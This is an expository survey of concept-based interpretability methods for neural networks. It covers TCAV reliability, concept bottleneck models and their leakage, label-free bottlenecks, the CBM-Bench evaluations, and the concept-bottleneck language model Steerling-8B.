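Directions can also depend on position. Examples with stripes on the left produce a direction that means "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used this to test a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The direction for stripes on the left had a high score for that class, while the direction for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random directions, so the network treated the two positions differently.

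The proposed remedies are to test several layers, to check that the directions for related concepts are as similar or different as one would expect, and to map which parts of the picture contribute most to a direction. In photos of skin, such a map showed that the direction for "dark borders" depended mainly on the top edge. Flipping the example photos at random made the classifier more accurate, but the direction still depended more on some parts of the picture than on others.

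### What a high score supports

In the same paper, Nicolson and colleagues apply these checks to a network they trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They built directions for signs that dermatologists use, with 70 photos per sign. The linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate with random photos as the contrast. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the contrast photos were ones that experts had marked as lacking the sign.

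But the switch also changed what the directions meant. The direction for "regular vascular structures" was now more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Both concepts used the same contrast set of photos without such structures, so both directions probably meant something like "has visible blood vessels". This problem wasn't apparent from the TCAV scores. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of directions could produce meaningful scores for the medical signs.

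A high TCAV score therefore supports only the claim that, at this layer, a small step in this direction raises the class score for most pictures of the class. Separate evidence is needed that the direction represents the named concept, and the linear classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of this. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke showed this with 148 concepts in *Probing the Probes* (2025). For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary classifier, collected horseless pictures that it mistook for horses, and trained a second classifier with those as its "horse" examples. On average, the second classifiers recognised the real concept with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary ones and 50 percent for guessing.

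The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity is expected, because the ordinary classifier selected the examples for the second direction. The accuracy result is more convincing. Pictures with no horse in them were enough to train a "horse" detector with most of the ordinary classifier's accuracy, presumably because it relied on fields, fences and other animals.

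Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that people are too trusting of directions they have labelled themselves. Researchers rarely question a direction they trained on pictures of horses, though they closely examine one that software found without examples, to decide what to call it. The team suggests testing a direction on deliberately difficult pictures and checking whether it responds to the part of the picture that contains the concept and still works after the picture is changed.

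The choice of examples affects other concept-based methods too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different example datasets led to very different explanations. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) traced a related error to concept labels borrowed from other datasets in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

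Part of the trouble comes from the linear classifier itself. Its job is to separate two sets of pictures, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that it will use signals unrelated to the concept if they help. They propose directions that follow the concept's own signal instead. A simple version subtracts one average from another:

v = (average activations of concept pictures) − (average activations of contrast pictures)

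This reduces the influence of unrelated signals, but if all the striped pictures contain grass, the difference between the averages will also include a signal for grass.

### Scores that don't settle

Even with well-chosen examples, the TCAV score can change from run to run, for example from 0.7 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. They expected the variance of the score to fall too, but in most of their experiments it levelled off.

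Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to some pictures having a sensitivity close to zero, like photo D in the example above. Turning v by less than three degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.77, 0.638), changes photo D's sensitivity from 0.12 to −0.11, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among many runs and averaging the scores.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) argues against dividing the pictures, because doing so makes each direction noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. It proposes training one direction on all the pictures and replacing each yes-or-no vote with a graded one, Φ(S/τ), where S is the photo's sensitivity, τ is the uncertainty in S, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. If τ is 0.3 for all five zebra photos, the same small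 turn moves the score from 0.73 to 0.65 instead of from 0.8 to 0.6. This seems the better fix because it removes the sudden jump at zero that causes the problem, though the guarantees assume normally distributed errors.

Retraining the network can also change the result. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* applied TCAV to networks that detect an irregular heartbeat. Of nine combinations of concept and layer, three gave the same result across five independently trained networks, two were inconclusive and four showed signs of changing direction. Each explanation may have been correct for its own network, but a hospital couldn't assume that an old explanation still applied after retraining its network.

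### Artefacts the network never met

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran the harder version of the caption test. They trained a network to classify skin photos, then audited it with photos to which they had added a fake microscope lens, mostly photos of melanomas. None of the training photos had the lens, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it, but scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high.

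The team then added a timestamp that was not in any network's training data to the audit photos, and varied how often it appeared together with the lens. Although only the photos changed and the network stayed the same, the standard method's score for the timestamp ranged from 0.5 to 11 percent of the total importance, which the method divided among 18 concepts and classes. The correct score might not be exactly zero, because a network can respond to something that was absent from its training data.

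Rane and colleagues' alternative, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. Both unfamiliar artefacts explained less than 1 percent in the layers they checked. When the team trained networks on photos in which the lens did indicate melanoma, the lens explained more of the variation in the final output as that link grew stronger, up to 43 percent.

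ICON still makes sizeable errors. In simulations with known answers, it assigned about 22 percent of the importance to the wrong concepts in the layer before the output, compared with 39 percent for the best rival. It also reports the share of the variation that the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large share can mean that the auditor's list is missing something the network uses, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way a linear method can't detect.

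## Predicting through named concepts: knee X-rays and bird species

TCAV and ICON look for concepts in a finished network, which may never have learned them. A concept bottleneck model avoids the search, because its designers choose the concepts before training and make the network compute its answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary image network into one. They resized one layer so that it had exactly one number per concept, and trained each number to match a human label. The first part of the network, g, turns a picture x into concept values ĉ, and the second part, f, turns those values into an answer ŷ:

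ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Nothing else about the picture reaches f. To see whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur, a radiologist can change the value for "bone spur" and run f again.

Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a modern version could match their accuracy.

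### Ten signs of arthritis and 112 features of birds

Their first dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The model predicts the severity grade that radiologists gave each knee, on a scale that Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels, 0 to 3. The concepts are ten signs that radiologists also graded: bone spurs and hardened bone at four places each, and narrowing of the joint space on each side of the knee. Radiologists use these signs to decide the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rarer signs, including cysts, because there were too few examples to learn from, so the model's explanations cannot include them.

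The labels are also incomplete. Radiologists recorded joint-space narrowing for everyone, but they recorded the other signs only for patients who reached the standard X-ray threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset has zeros for these other signs for everyone else, so a zero for bone spurs sometimes means that nobody recorded whether the patient had any.

The second dataset has 11,788 photos of birds from 200 species. Online workers, who weren't bird experts, had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, and they often disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photo of a species the majority's label, so if most crows in the data were marked as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

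*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, discussed next, makes the resulting difference explicit.

The 2021 paper points out that two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, whereas all birds of one species have the same labels. A bird network could therefore recognise the species and then predict its usual attributes, including those of the belly when the photo doesn't show it.

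### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the pictures, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts only meet when someone uses the model. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

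error in the answer + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

A large λ keeps the concept values close to their labels. As λ approaches zero, the labels lose their hold and the model becomes an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, and obtained these results:

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
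| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. On the birds it reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points, with the smallest loss under joint training, which could adjust the concept values to help predict the answer. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they made the approach popular again by showing that the loss in accuracy could be small.

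The models also predicted the concepts fairly accurately. The bird models got about 97 percent of the attributes right, compared with 91 percent for linear probes on the ordinary network. For these attributes, at least, training a model to predict the concepts worked better than looking for them after training.

In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63 percent of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48 percent. Many species share an attribute like black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck was less likely to link it to any one of them.

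### Correcting a concept at test time

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who corrects the model's concepts. A program, rather than a radiologist, replaced some of the predicted values with the recorded ones and ran f again. Replacing the values of two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so a radiologist and a model might do better together than either does alone. Koh and colleagues say that careful studies with people would be needed to establish this.

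The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how the model was trained. When all ten concepts were replaced with their true values, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected, because its f had learned from true labels. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with a λ of only 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values made its grades slightly worse.

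Correcting the bird models was more awkward because, in the sequential and joint versions, f receives raw scores instead of yes or no, and no score obviously means "definitely yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for yes and the 5th for no. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only for parts visible in the photo. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and the corrections assume that all birds of a species look alike.

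### How 0.61 and 0.64 can name a species

Corrections can backfire when a concept's value carries more information than its label suggests, which is known as leakage. Here is an invented example. A model has to tell four equally common species apart using one concept, "yellow belly". Joint training settles on these values:

| Species | Yellow belly? | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | yes | 0.61 |
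| Yellow warbler | yes | 0.64 |
| Crow | no | 0.08 |
| Gull | no | 0.12 |

The concept is 100 percent accurate if values above 0.5 count as yes. A yes-or-no fact can only narrow four species down to two, but f can identify all four from these values. It separates the goldfinch from the warbler by the second decimal place, which the reasonable-sounding explanation "goldfinch, because the belly is yellow" leaves out. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the goldfinch's belly is yellow and raises the value from 0.61 to 1. If f has learned to answer "warbler" for anything above 0.625, it will now misidentify the goldfinch, even though the birdwatcher was right about the belly.

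Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a concept-to-label leakage score:

CTL = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

Here y is the correct answer, c is the predicted concept value and c* is the true concept label. H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine y. I(c, y) is how much knowing c reduces that uncertainty.

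With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. The true label halves the possibilities, so I(c*, y) is 1 bit. The predicted value identifies the species, so I(c, y) is 2 bits.

CTL = max(0, 2/2 − 1/2) = 0.5

Half of the information needed to name the species has leaked through "yellow belly". For a model with many concepts, Parisini and colleagues average the scores. A score of zero doesn't rule out a leak, because mistakes in predicting a concept reduce I(c, y) and can cancel out the leak's effect on the score.

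Across eight datasets, the score correlated with the accuracy lost to leakage after all concepts had been corrected. The correlation ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for pictures of simple 3D shapes, and was 0.72 for the birds. High concept accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the 3D shapes, and both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other ended up 67 percentage points below what a classifier could achieve with the true concepts.

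Rountree and colleagues found that, in a bird model, attributes already labelled absent accounted for most of the change in the output. Leakage would also explain this odd result.

### Causes and remedies

The most obvious cause of leakage is a small λ, which lets the model neglect the concept labels. Raising λ helps up to a point, but leakage levelled off above zero in Parisini and colleagues' experiments. Very large values of λ sometimes stopped the model from learning its task. On one simple dataset, only three of five training runs reached 90 percent accuracy when λ was 10 or more.

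Another cause of leakage is a format that can hold more information than the concept needs. A probability between 0 and 1 can carry extra information in its decimals, as in the goldfinch example, and a raw score with no upper or lower limit leaked even more. Concept embedding models give each concept a whole list of numbers. Earlier work on the birds had found that these models' accuracy stayed essentially the same with up to 90 percent of the concepts removed, so they probably don't rely on the concepts very much.

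These embedding models still often respond well to corrections, partly because their training can include simulated corrections. Each concept has one list of numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction selects the right one. The model can therefore learn to put extra information about the answer in whichever list a truthful correction would select. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this on two of five datasets. A model that gets worse when corrected is leaking, but improvement doesn't rule leakage out.

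Leakage also increases when the vocabulary lacks a concept the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The model may then learn to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly alter them. When the team removed concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when f was too simple for the real relationship between concepts and answer, which is a problem because designers often choose a simple f to make the model easier to understand.

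Parisini and colleagues recommend starting with the true concept labels and training several versions of f on them, from simple to complex. If none is accurate enough, the vocabulary is incomplete, and the designers should find more concepts or accept that the dataset doesn't suit this kind of model. If the vocabulary is good enough, they can choose a format no richer than the labels and use the leakage scores to tune λ.

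The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to use hard concepts, which means training the two parts independently and rounding each value to yes or no before passing it to f. In the example, 0.61 and 0.64 both become "yes", making the goldfinch indistinguishable from the warbler. Soft concepts keep the decimals, so some risk of leakage remains.

### Labels from elsewhere

All of this assumes that someone has labelled the concepts for every training picture, which Koh and colleagues acknowledged as a drawback. They argued that the labelling could sometimes be worth the effort. On the knees, a sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network, and a doctor who is already looking at an X-ray can add labels with little extra work. But few datasets have concept labels, and most have no expert already examining the pictures who could add them.

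Post-hoc concept bottleneck models are meant to avoid this problem. They keep a trained network unchanged, learn a small layer that turns its activations into concept values, and train a new final layer to compute the answer from those values. The examples used to learn the concepts can come from another dataset, such as Broden, which has labels for many textures, objects and parts.

The other option is to label the task's own pictures with a vision-language model, which connects pictures with text. "Label-free" bottlenecks use a model such as CLIP to score how well each picture matches a phrase like "yellow belly". Another version uses Grounding DINO, a detector that searches a picture for whatever a phrase describes. A language model such as GPT-3 can also write the list of concepts, so no person chooses the terms or provides the examples.

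These models are often about as accurate as the original network. Schmalwasser and colleagues show how little that proves.

### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

They replaced the learned concepts with random ones, each a randomly weighted sum of the activations, and trained only the final layer. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photos in 100 categories, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of random concepts grew. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size, and they saw the same pattern on three other datasets.

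A small example shows why. Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and computes the score 3h₁ − h₂. Now define two arbitrary concepts:

c₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

c₂ = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

These equations can be solved for h₁ and h₂, so no information has been lost:

h₁ = 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂

h₂ = 0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂

Substituting them into the score gives 3h₁ − h₂ = c₁ + 3c₂, so the new final layer can reproduce the network's output perfectly. If someone labels c₁ "striped" and c₂ "yellow", the model will produce meaningless explanations in which yellow matters three times as much as stripes.

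Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these tend to vary in far fewer independent directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if there are only m such directions and the original final layer is linear, then m random concepts are almost certainly enough to recover the network's predictions exactly. A long list of concepts therefore barely limits the information available for prediction.

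### Borrowed examples and systematic mistakes

The team tested the concepts separately from the answers, using artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. The task was to sort single objects into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". For each bottleneck, they compared its learned final layer with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Fixed rule |
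|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenes where all objects share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Scenes where at least one object has it | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

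All eight models answered almost perfectly with the learned final layer, so anyone who checked only the answers would have approved them all. With the fixed rule, the model that used Grounding DINO's labels barely beat guessing, which would score about 3 percent.

The fourth row shows the effect a shift between datasets can have. "Striped" means the same thing in an abstract pattern as on a small square, but the two pictures produce different activations, so a boundary that separates striped from plain patterns may be in the wrong place for squares. This model's concepts were 98 percent accurate on its own kind of pictures, so testing them there would not have revealed the problem.

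Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. An engineer trains a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of the borrowed pictures from those of the task's pictures. If its error rate is ε, the estimated gap between the datasets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. This gap correlated with the concepts' loss of accuracy at above 0.9 for the shapes and above 0.85 for the birds. The check seems well worth running because it takes so little work.

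The fifth row is the most surprising. A quarter of the labels were wrong, yet the learned concepts were 98 percent accurate. Random mistakes are no more common in one kind of picture than another, so they tend to cancel out. Systematic mistakes don't. If a labelling model reports "boat" whenever it detects water, a network trained on its labels will learn that water is part of being a boat. In mathematical terms, the learned concept stays correct if, for every activation hⱼ,

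average of (given label − true label) × hⱼ = 0

The errors of all three vision-language models correlated with the activations on both the shapes and the birds, while the random errors showed only the few correlations expected by chance.

Plain shapes on a white background are unlike the photos these labelling models learned from, so the table probably exaggerates how badly they do on ordinary pictures. The measures also rank the models differently. Schmalwasser and colleagues rank Grounding DINO as the best of the three because its errors had the weakest average correlation with the activations, 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. It also led to the most accurate concepts, but the worst result with the fixed rule, presumably because it often failed to detect concepts that were there. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a labeller can score well on concepts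 even if it marks them absent too often, but getting the class right requires the shape, colour and texture to all be right.

### Hard and soft concepts on CBM-Bench

Most papers on concept bottlenecks still report little beyond the accuracy of the answers and the concepts. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, propose a broader set of tests for models trained with concept labels:

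- Grounding: does the evidence for a concept come from the right part of the picture, and does the prediction change when the concept does?
- Leakage, using the CTL score.
- Purity: does each true concept match one predicted concept much better than any other?
- Completeness: how quickly does accuracy fall as the most useful concepts are removed, and recover as they return?
- Coherence: does a concept pick out similar-looking regions in different pictures?

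They compared six models with labelled concepts. The soft ones were an ordinary joint bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a "minimal" version that adds noise to the concept values during training. The hard ones were a model that predicts concepts one after another and two versions of a model that learns how concepts vary together. (They also tested five models without concept labels, three of which use sparse autoencoders.) These were the accuracies on the final task:

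| Dataset | Ordinary network | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 70–74% | 72–73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80–83% | 52–70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71–75% | 9–10% |

Hard concepts leaked almost nothing and were purer on all three datasets. On the birds, they were about as accurate as soft concepts, so there was little reason to prefer the soft ones. Hard concepts limit accuracy more on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes. Many classes share the same parts, so even a classifier given the true concept labels gets only about 12 percent right.

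Most of the soft models' 71 to 75 percent on PartImageNet must therefore come from information in the concept values other than which parts are present, even though the concepts were 98 to 99 percent accurate. Alshami and colleagues suggest that such high concept accuracy limits leakage, which is hard to reconcile with these figures or with Parisini and colleagues' results on 3D shapes. CTL may understate the leakage here because it examines one concept at a time, and small amounts from 40 concepts can add up. The hard models' 10 percent is poor, but it accurately reflects how little the vocabulary can explain.

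Hard concepts didn't solve the grounding problem. One test uses artificial bird pictures with one attribute swapped for another. The six models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 percent of the time and correctly reported the old one as absent 50 to 61 percent of the time. Most of them had scored about 96 percent on the concepts in ordinary bird photos. They seem to have largely memorised each species' list of attributes, which the species-wide labels make easy.

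A second grounding test measures how much of the evidence for a concept falls inside the region that people marked for it. With one common highlighting method, the share was 26 to 40 percent for the birds and 6 to 7 percent for Pascal-Part, where a low share is weaker evidence of poor grounding because many parts are tiny. Another method gave 53 to 68 percent for the birds. The test gives reason to worry about grounding in general, but I wouldn't use it to choose between models, because the methods often ranked them differently.

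Alshami and colleagues also add up scores for leakage, grounding and purity to get an "intervention risk", which is lower for hard concepts. The combined score doesn't measure what happens when someone corrects a concept.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

When a model decides through named concepts, the picture can affect the answer only through the listed values. If f is a single weighted sum, as in Koh and colleagues' bird models, we can calculate exactly how much each value contributed and how changing it would change the answer. The last step is then causally faithful by design. With hard, independently trained concepts, the answer also can't depend on extra information encoded in the decimals of the concept values.

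The design doesn't guarantee that each value measures the concept it is named after. A "yes" for "yellow belly" may come from the bird's overall shape or from the background, and f will use it the same way. Someone still has to test each concept on pictures from the task, including altered ones where only the concept changes.

Even a correct concept explains only the model's prediction, not the disease. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts arthritis partly from swelling. Setting "swelling" to zero in the model would lower the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling in a real knee might not improve the arthritis. A patient could easily mistake the model's explanation for medical advice to reduce the swelling.

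Factors missing from the list of concepts remain the hardest problem. A hard bottleneck loses them, and a soft one may hide them in the values of the named concepts. Koh and colleagues mention a third option, a side channel that carries unnamed information straight from the picture to the answer. This at least makes it visible that the list is incomplete. But the channel may also carry information about the named concepts, so correcting one of them no longer has a clear effect on the answer, and Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can come to rely almost entirely on the channel. Designers of a bottleneck for text generation face the same problem on a larger scale, because no list of concepts covers everything people write about.

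## A language model trained with 33,732 named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers and a concept bottleneck just before its output. Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and its developers, Madsen and colleagues, described it in a technical report dated June 2026. The model combines 33,732 named concepts with about 100,000 others that it learns on its own and a residual that holds whatever is left.

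Guide Labs calls *Steerling-8B* (2026) the first interpretable model that can trace any piece of its output to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. Nearly all the results below come from the company, which launched a product built on the model in June 2026. Guide Labs reports its failures in some detail, which makes its numbers easier to trust, but few outsiders have tested the model.

Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in tokens that the training process has blanked out at random.

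### From 14 million tags to a vocabulary

Koh and colleagues could use human labels for ten signs of arthritis. Nobody can label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built Atlas, a system in which language models do most of the work:

1. The team cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each about a paragraph long. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags. For a passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon, the tags included "anime", "lighthearted" and "lure-use". This produced nearly 14 million different tags.
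2. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together.
3. The Mistral model scored how well each cluster held together, and the team discarded about 17,000 clusters.
4. The Mistral model wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, based on 50 to 100 of its tags. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.
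5. The team trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million labelled chunks and used it to label 11 billion chunks of training text.

The team also wrote lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment, which brought the total to 33,732. People directly chose fewer than one in 250 of the terms and influenced the rest by choosing the documents and the kinds of tag to ask for. Science makes up 38 percent of the vocabulary and medicine 8 percent. Madsen and colleagues attribute these shares to the mix of documents.

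The labels became less relevant to the text at each stage. The Mistral model rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, and the original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts 3.50 and the annotator's labels for new text 2.94. The team counted a score of 2 as a success, although the rating instructions define it as "tangentially related". Human ratings of small samples of the tags and concepts were about 0.4 points higher, so the model's ratings don't seem to be inflated. The bigger concern is that the same model wrote the tags, named the clusters and rated the results. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random labelling errors tend to cancel out while systematic ones don't, and a single model's misconceptions are likely to cause systematic errors.

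### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster. To check for this, the team took 100 concepts from across the subject areas and listed the words most typical of each one's chunks, using a measure called lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "lure" is one word in 10,000 overall but one in 200 in chunks labelled "fishing", its lift for that concept is 50.

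Nine annotators saw only these word lists. They named each list and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. In their 303 responses, they judged the words a recognisable concept 55 percent of the time, borderline 27 percent and incoherent 17 percent.

In a second phase, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

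| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the machine-written names fit the word lists. The lead over human names is less meaningful, because the annotators had only the word list, while the Mistral model had dozens of tags. The Atlas names' lead shrank from about 0.5 points to 0.22 on the least coherent lists, whereas a fluent guesser would presumably do about as well on those lists as on clear ones.

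The second phase covered about one concept in a thousand, and Madsen and colleagues say that it validates the naming method, not every individual concept. It also tested names against documents, before Steerling-8B was involved, so "consumer lending" could fit a set of documents perfectly and still poorly describe what the model learned from them.

To test the model itself, the team listed the tokens that each concept most encourages it to write, and asked the Mistral model how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The final version averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 3 means some tokens are relevant but many are off-topic, and 4 means most of them fit.

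### How the score for one word adds up

For each position in the text, the network's 32 layers produce a list of 4,096 activations, h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a set of weights W_y for each possible token y to get that token's score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Steerling-8B first splits h into parts. It computes an activation between 0 and 1 for every named concept (kᵢ) and every discovered concept (uⱼ). Each concept also has a fixed direction of its own, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. The model then forms the sum

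h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where the residual ε is whatever part of h the concepts miss. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active at each position, so no score has more than 160 concept terms.

In an invented example, the model has to fill the gap in "The bank refused the ___", and the two leading candidates are "loan" and "offer".

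| Part of the sum | Activation | Contribution to "loan" | Contribution to "offer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumer lending" (named) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 |
| "Formal tone" (named) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A discovered concept | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| Residual | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 5.6 | 3.1 |

"Loan" has the highest score by a wide margin. If an engineer sets "consumer lending" to zero and changes nothing else, we can work out the result without running the model. The score for "loan" falls to 2.0 and the score for "offer" falls to 2.2, so "offer" becomes the most likely word.

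### What the training rewards

The architecture provides slots for the concepts, but nothing in it makes the model use them as intended. Madsen and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise the sum of four errors, or losses:

- The language loss is the error in filling in the blanked-out tokens.
- The concept loss is the error in detecting the named concepts.
- The reconstruction loss pushes the discovered concepts to account for whatever the named ones leave out, so that the residual shrinks.
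- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

Detecting concepts takes an extra step, because the labels apply to whole chunks and don't identify the relevant words. The model combines its activations for the blanked-out tokens in a chunk into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

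k(chunk) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong activation is enough to bring the result close to 1, which allows some flexibility in where the concept appears in the chunk. The loss also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so the model learns to miss concepts that the annotator missed.

Two further measures discourage shortcuts. Training randomly removes the residual some of the time, so the model can't depend on it. To limit leakage, training also replaces the predicted values of the named concepts with the true labels, always at first and later half the time. In a smaller trial, phasing out the true labels completely left the match between concepts and their typical tokens at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the team kept using them half the time. The final stage of training the full-size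 model used no true labels, because they aren't available when the model is in use. There was no large drop in its match score, but none of the four interpretability measures the team tracked tests directly for leakage.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes its explanations meet five conditions. The first three define causal faithfulness, and the last two define semantic faithfulness.

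1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. The predicted and actual changes in the score may differ by at most a set tolerance, ξ.
3. Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the interventions, so its response isn't just a reaction to something strange.
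4. Interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The loan example shows agreement with a tolerance of zero, since the arithmetic gives the exact change in each score. Validity requires edits to stay within the range of values the model was trained on, which is one reason for using a diffusion model. To measure how much a word in the prompt mattered, an engineer has to compare the prompt with a version that lacks the word. This model was trained on text with many blanks, so the engineer can replace the word with a blank and stay within that range.

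### What an exact sum leaves open

The sum stays exact whatever the concepts are called. If someone swapped the labels "consumer lending" and "gardening", every number in the table would still be correct, and so would the prediction that the word changes to "offer". These correct results are therefore not evidence that the labels describe the concepts accurately.

The score would still split exactly if random directions replaced the learned concepts, though the residual would probably be larger. The residual is defined as h minus the concept parts, so the three parts always add up to h, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. So if nobody edits anything, the finished model gives the same output as it would with the concept module removed. Training, especially the random removal of the residual, makes the concepts more than an arbitrary way to divide the score.

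The split isn't the only possible one either. Steerling-8B has 134,928 concept directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so many combinations of concepts add up to the same h. Suppose the direction for "loan refusals" equals the sum of the directions for "loans" and "refusals". Then the model could represent the same state with one concept or with two, without changing any token's score. Fixing the vocabulary before training gives every run the same terms, which Madsen and colleagues argue makes explanations more comparable between runs, but a second run could still divide the credit among those terms differently.

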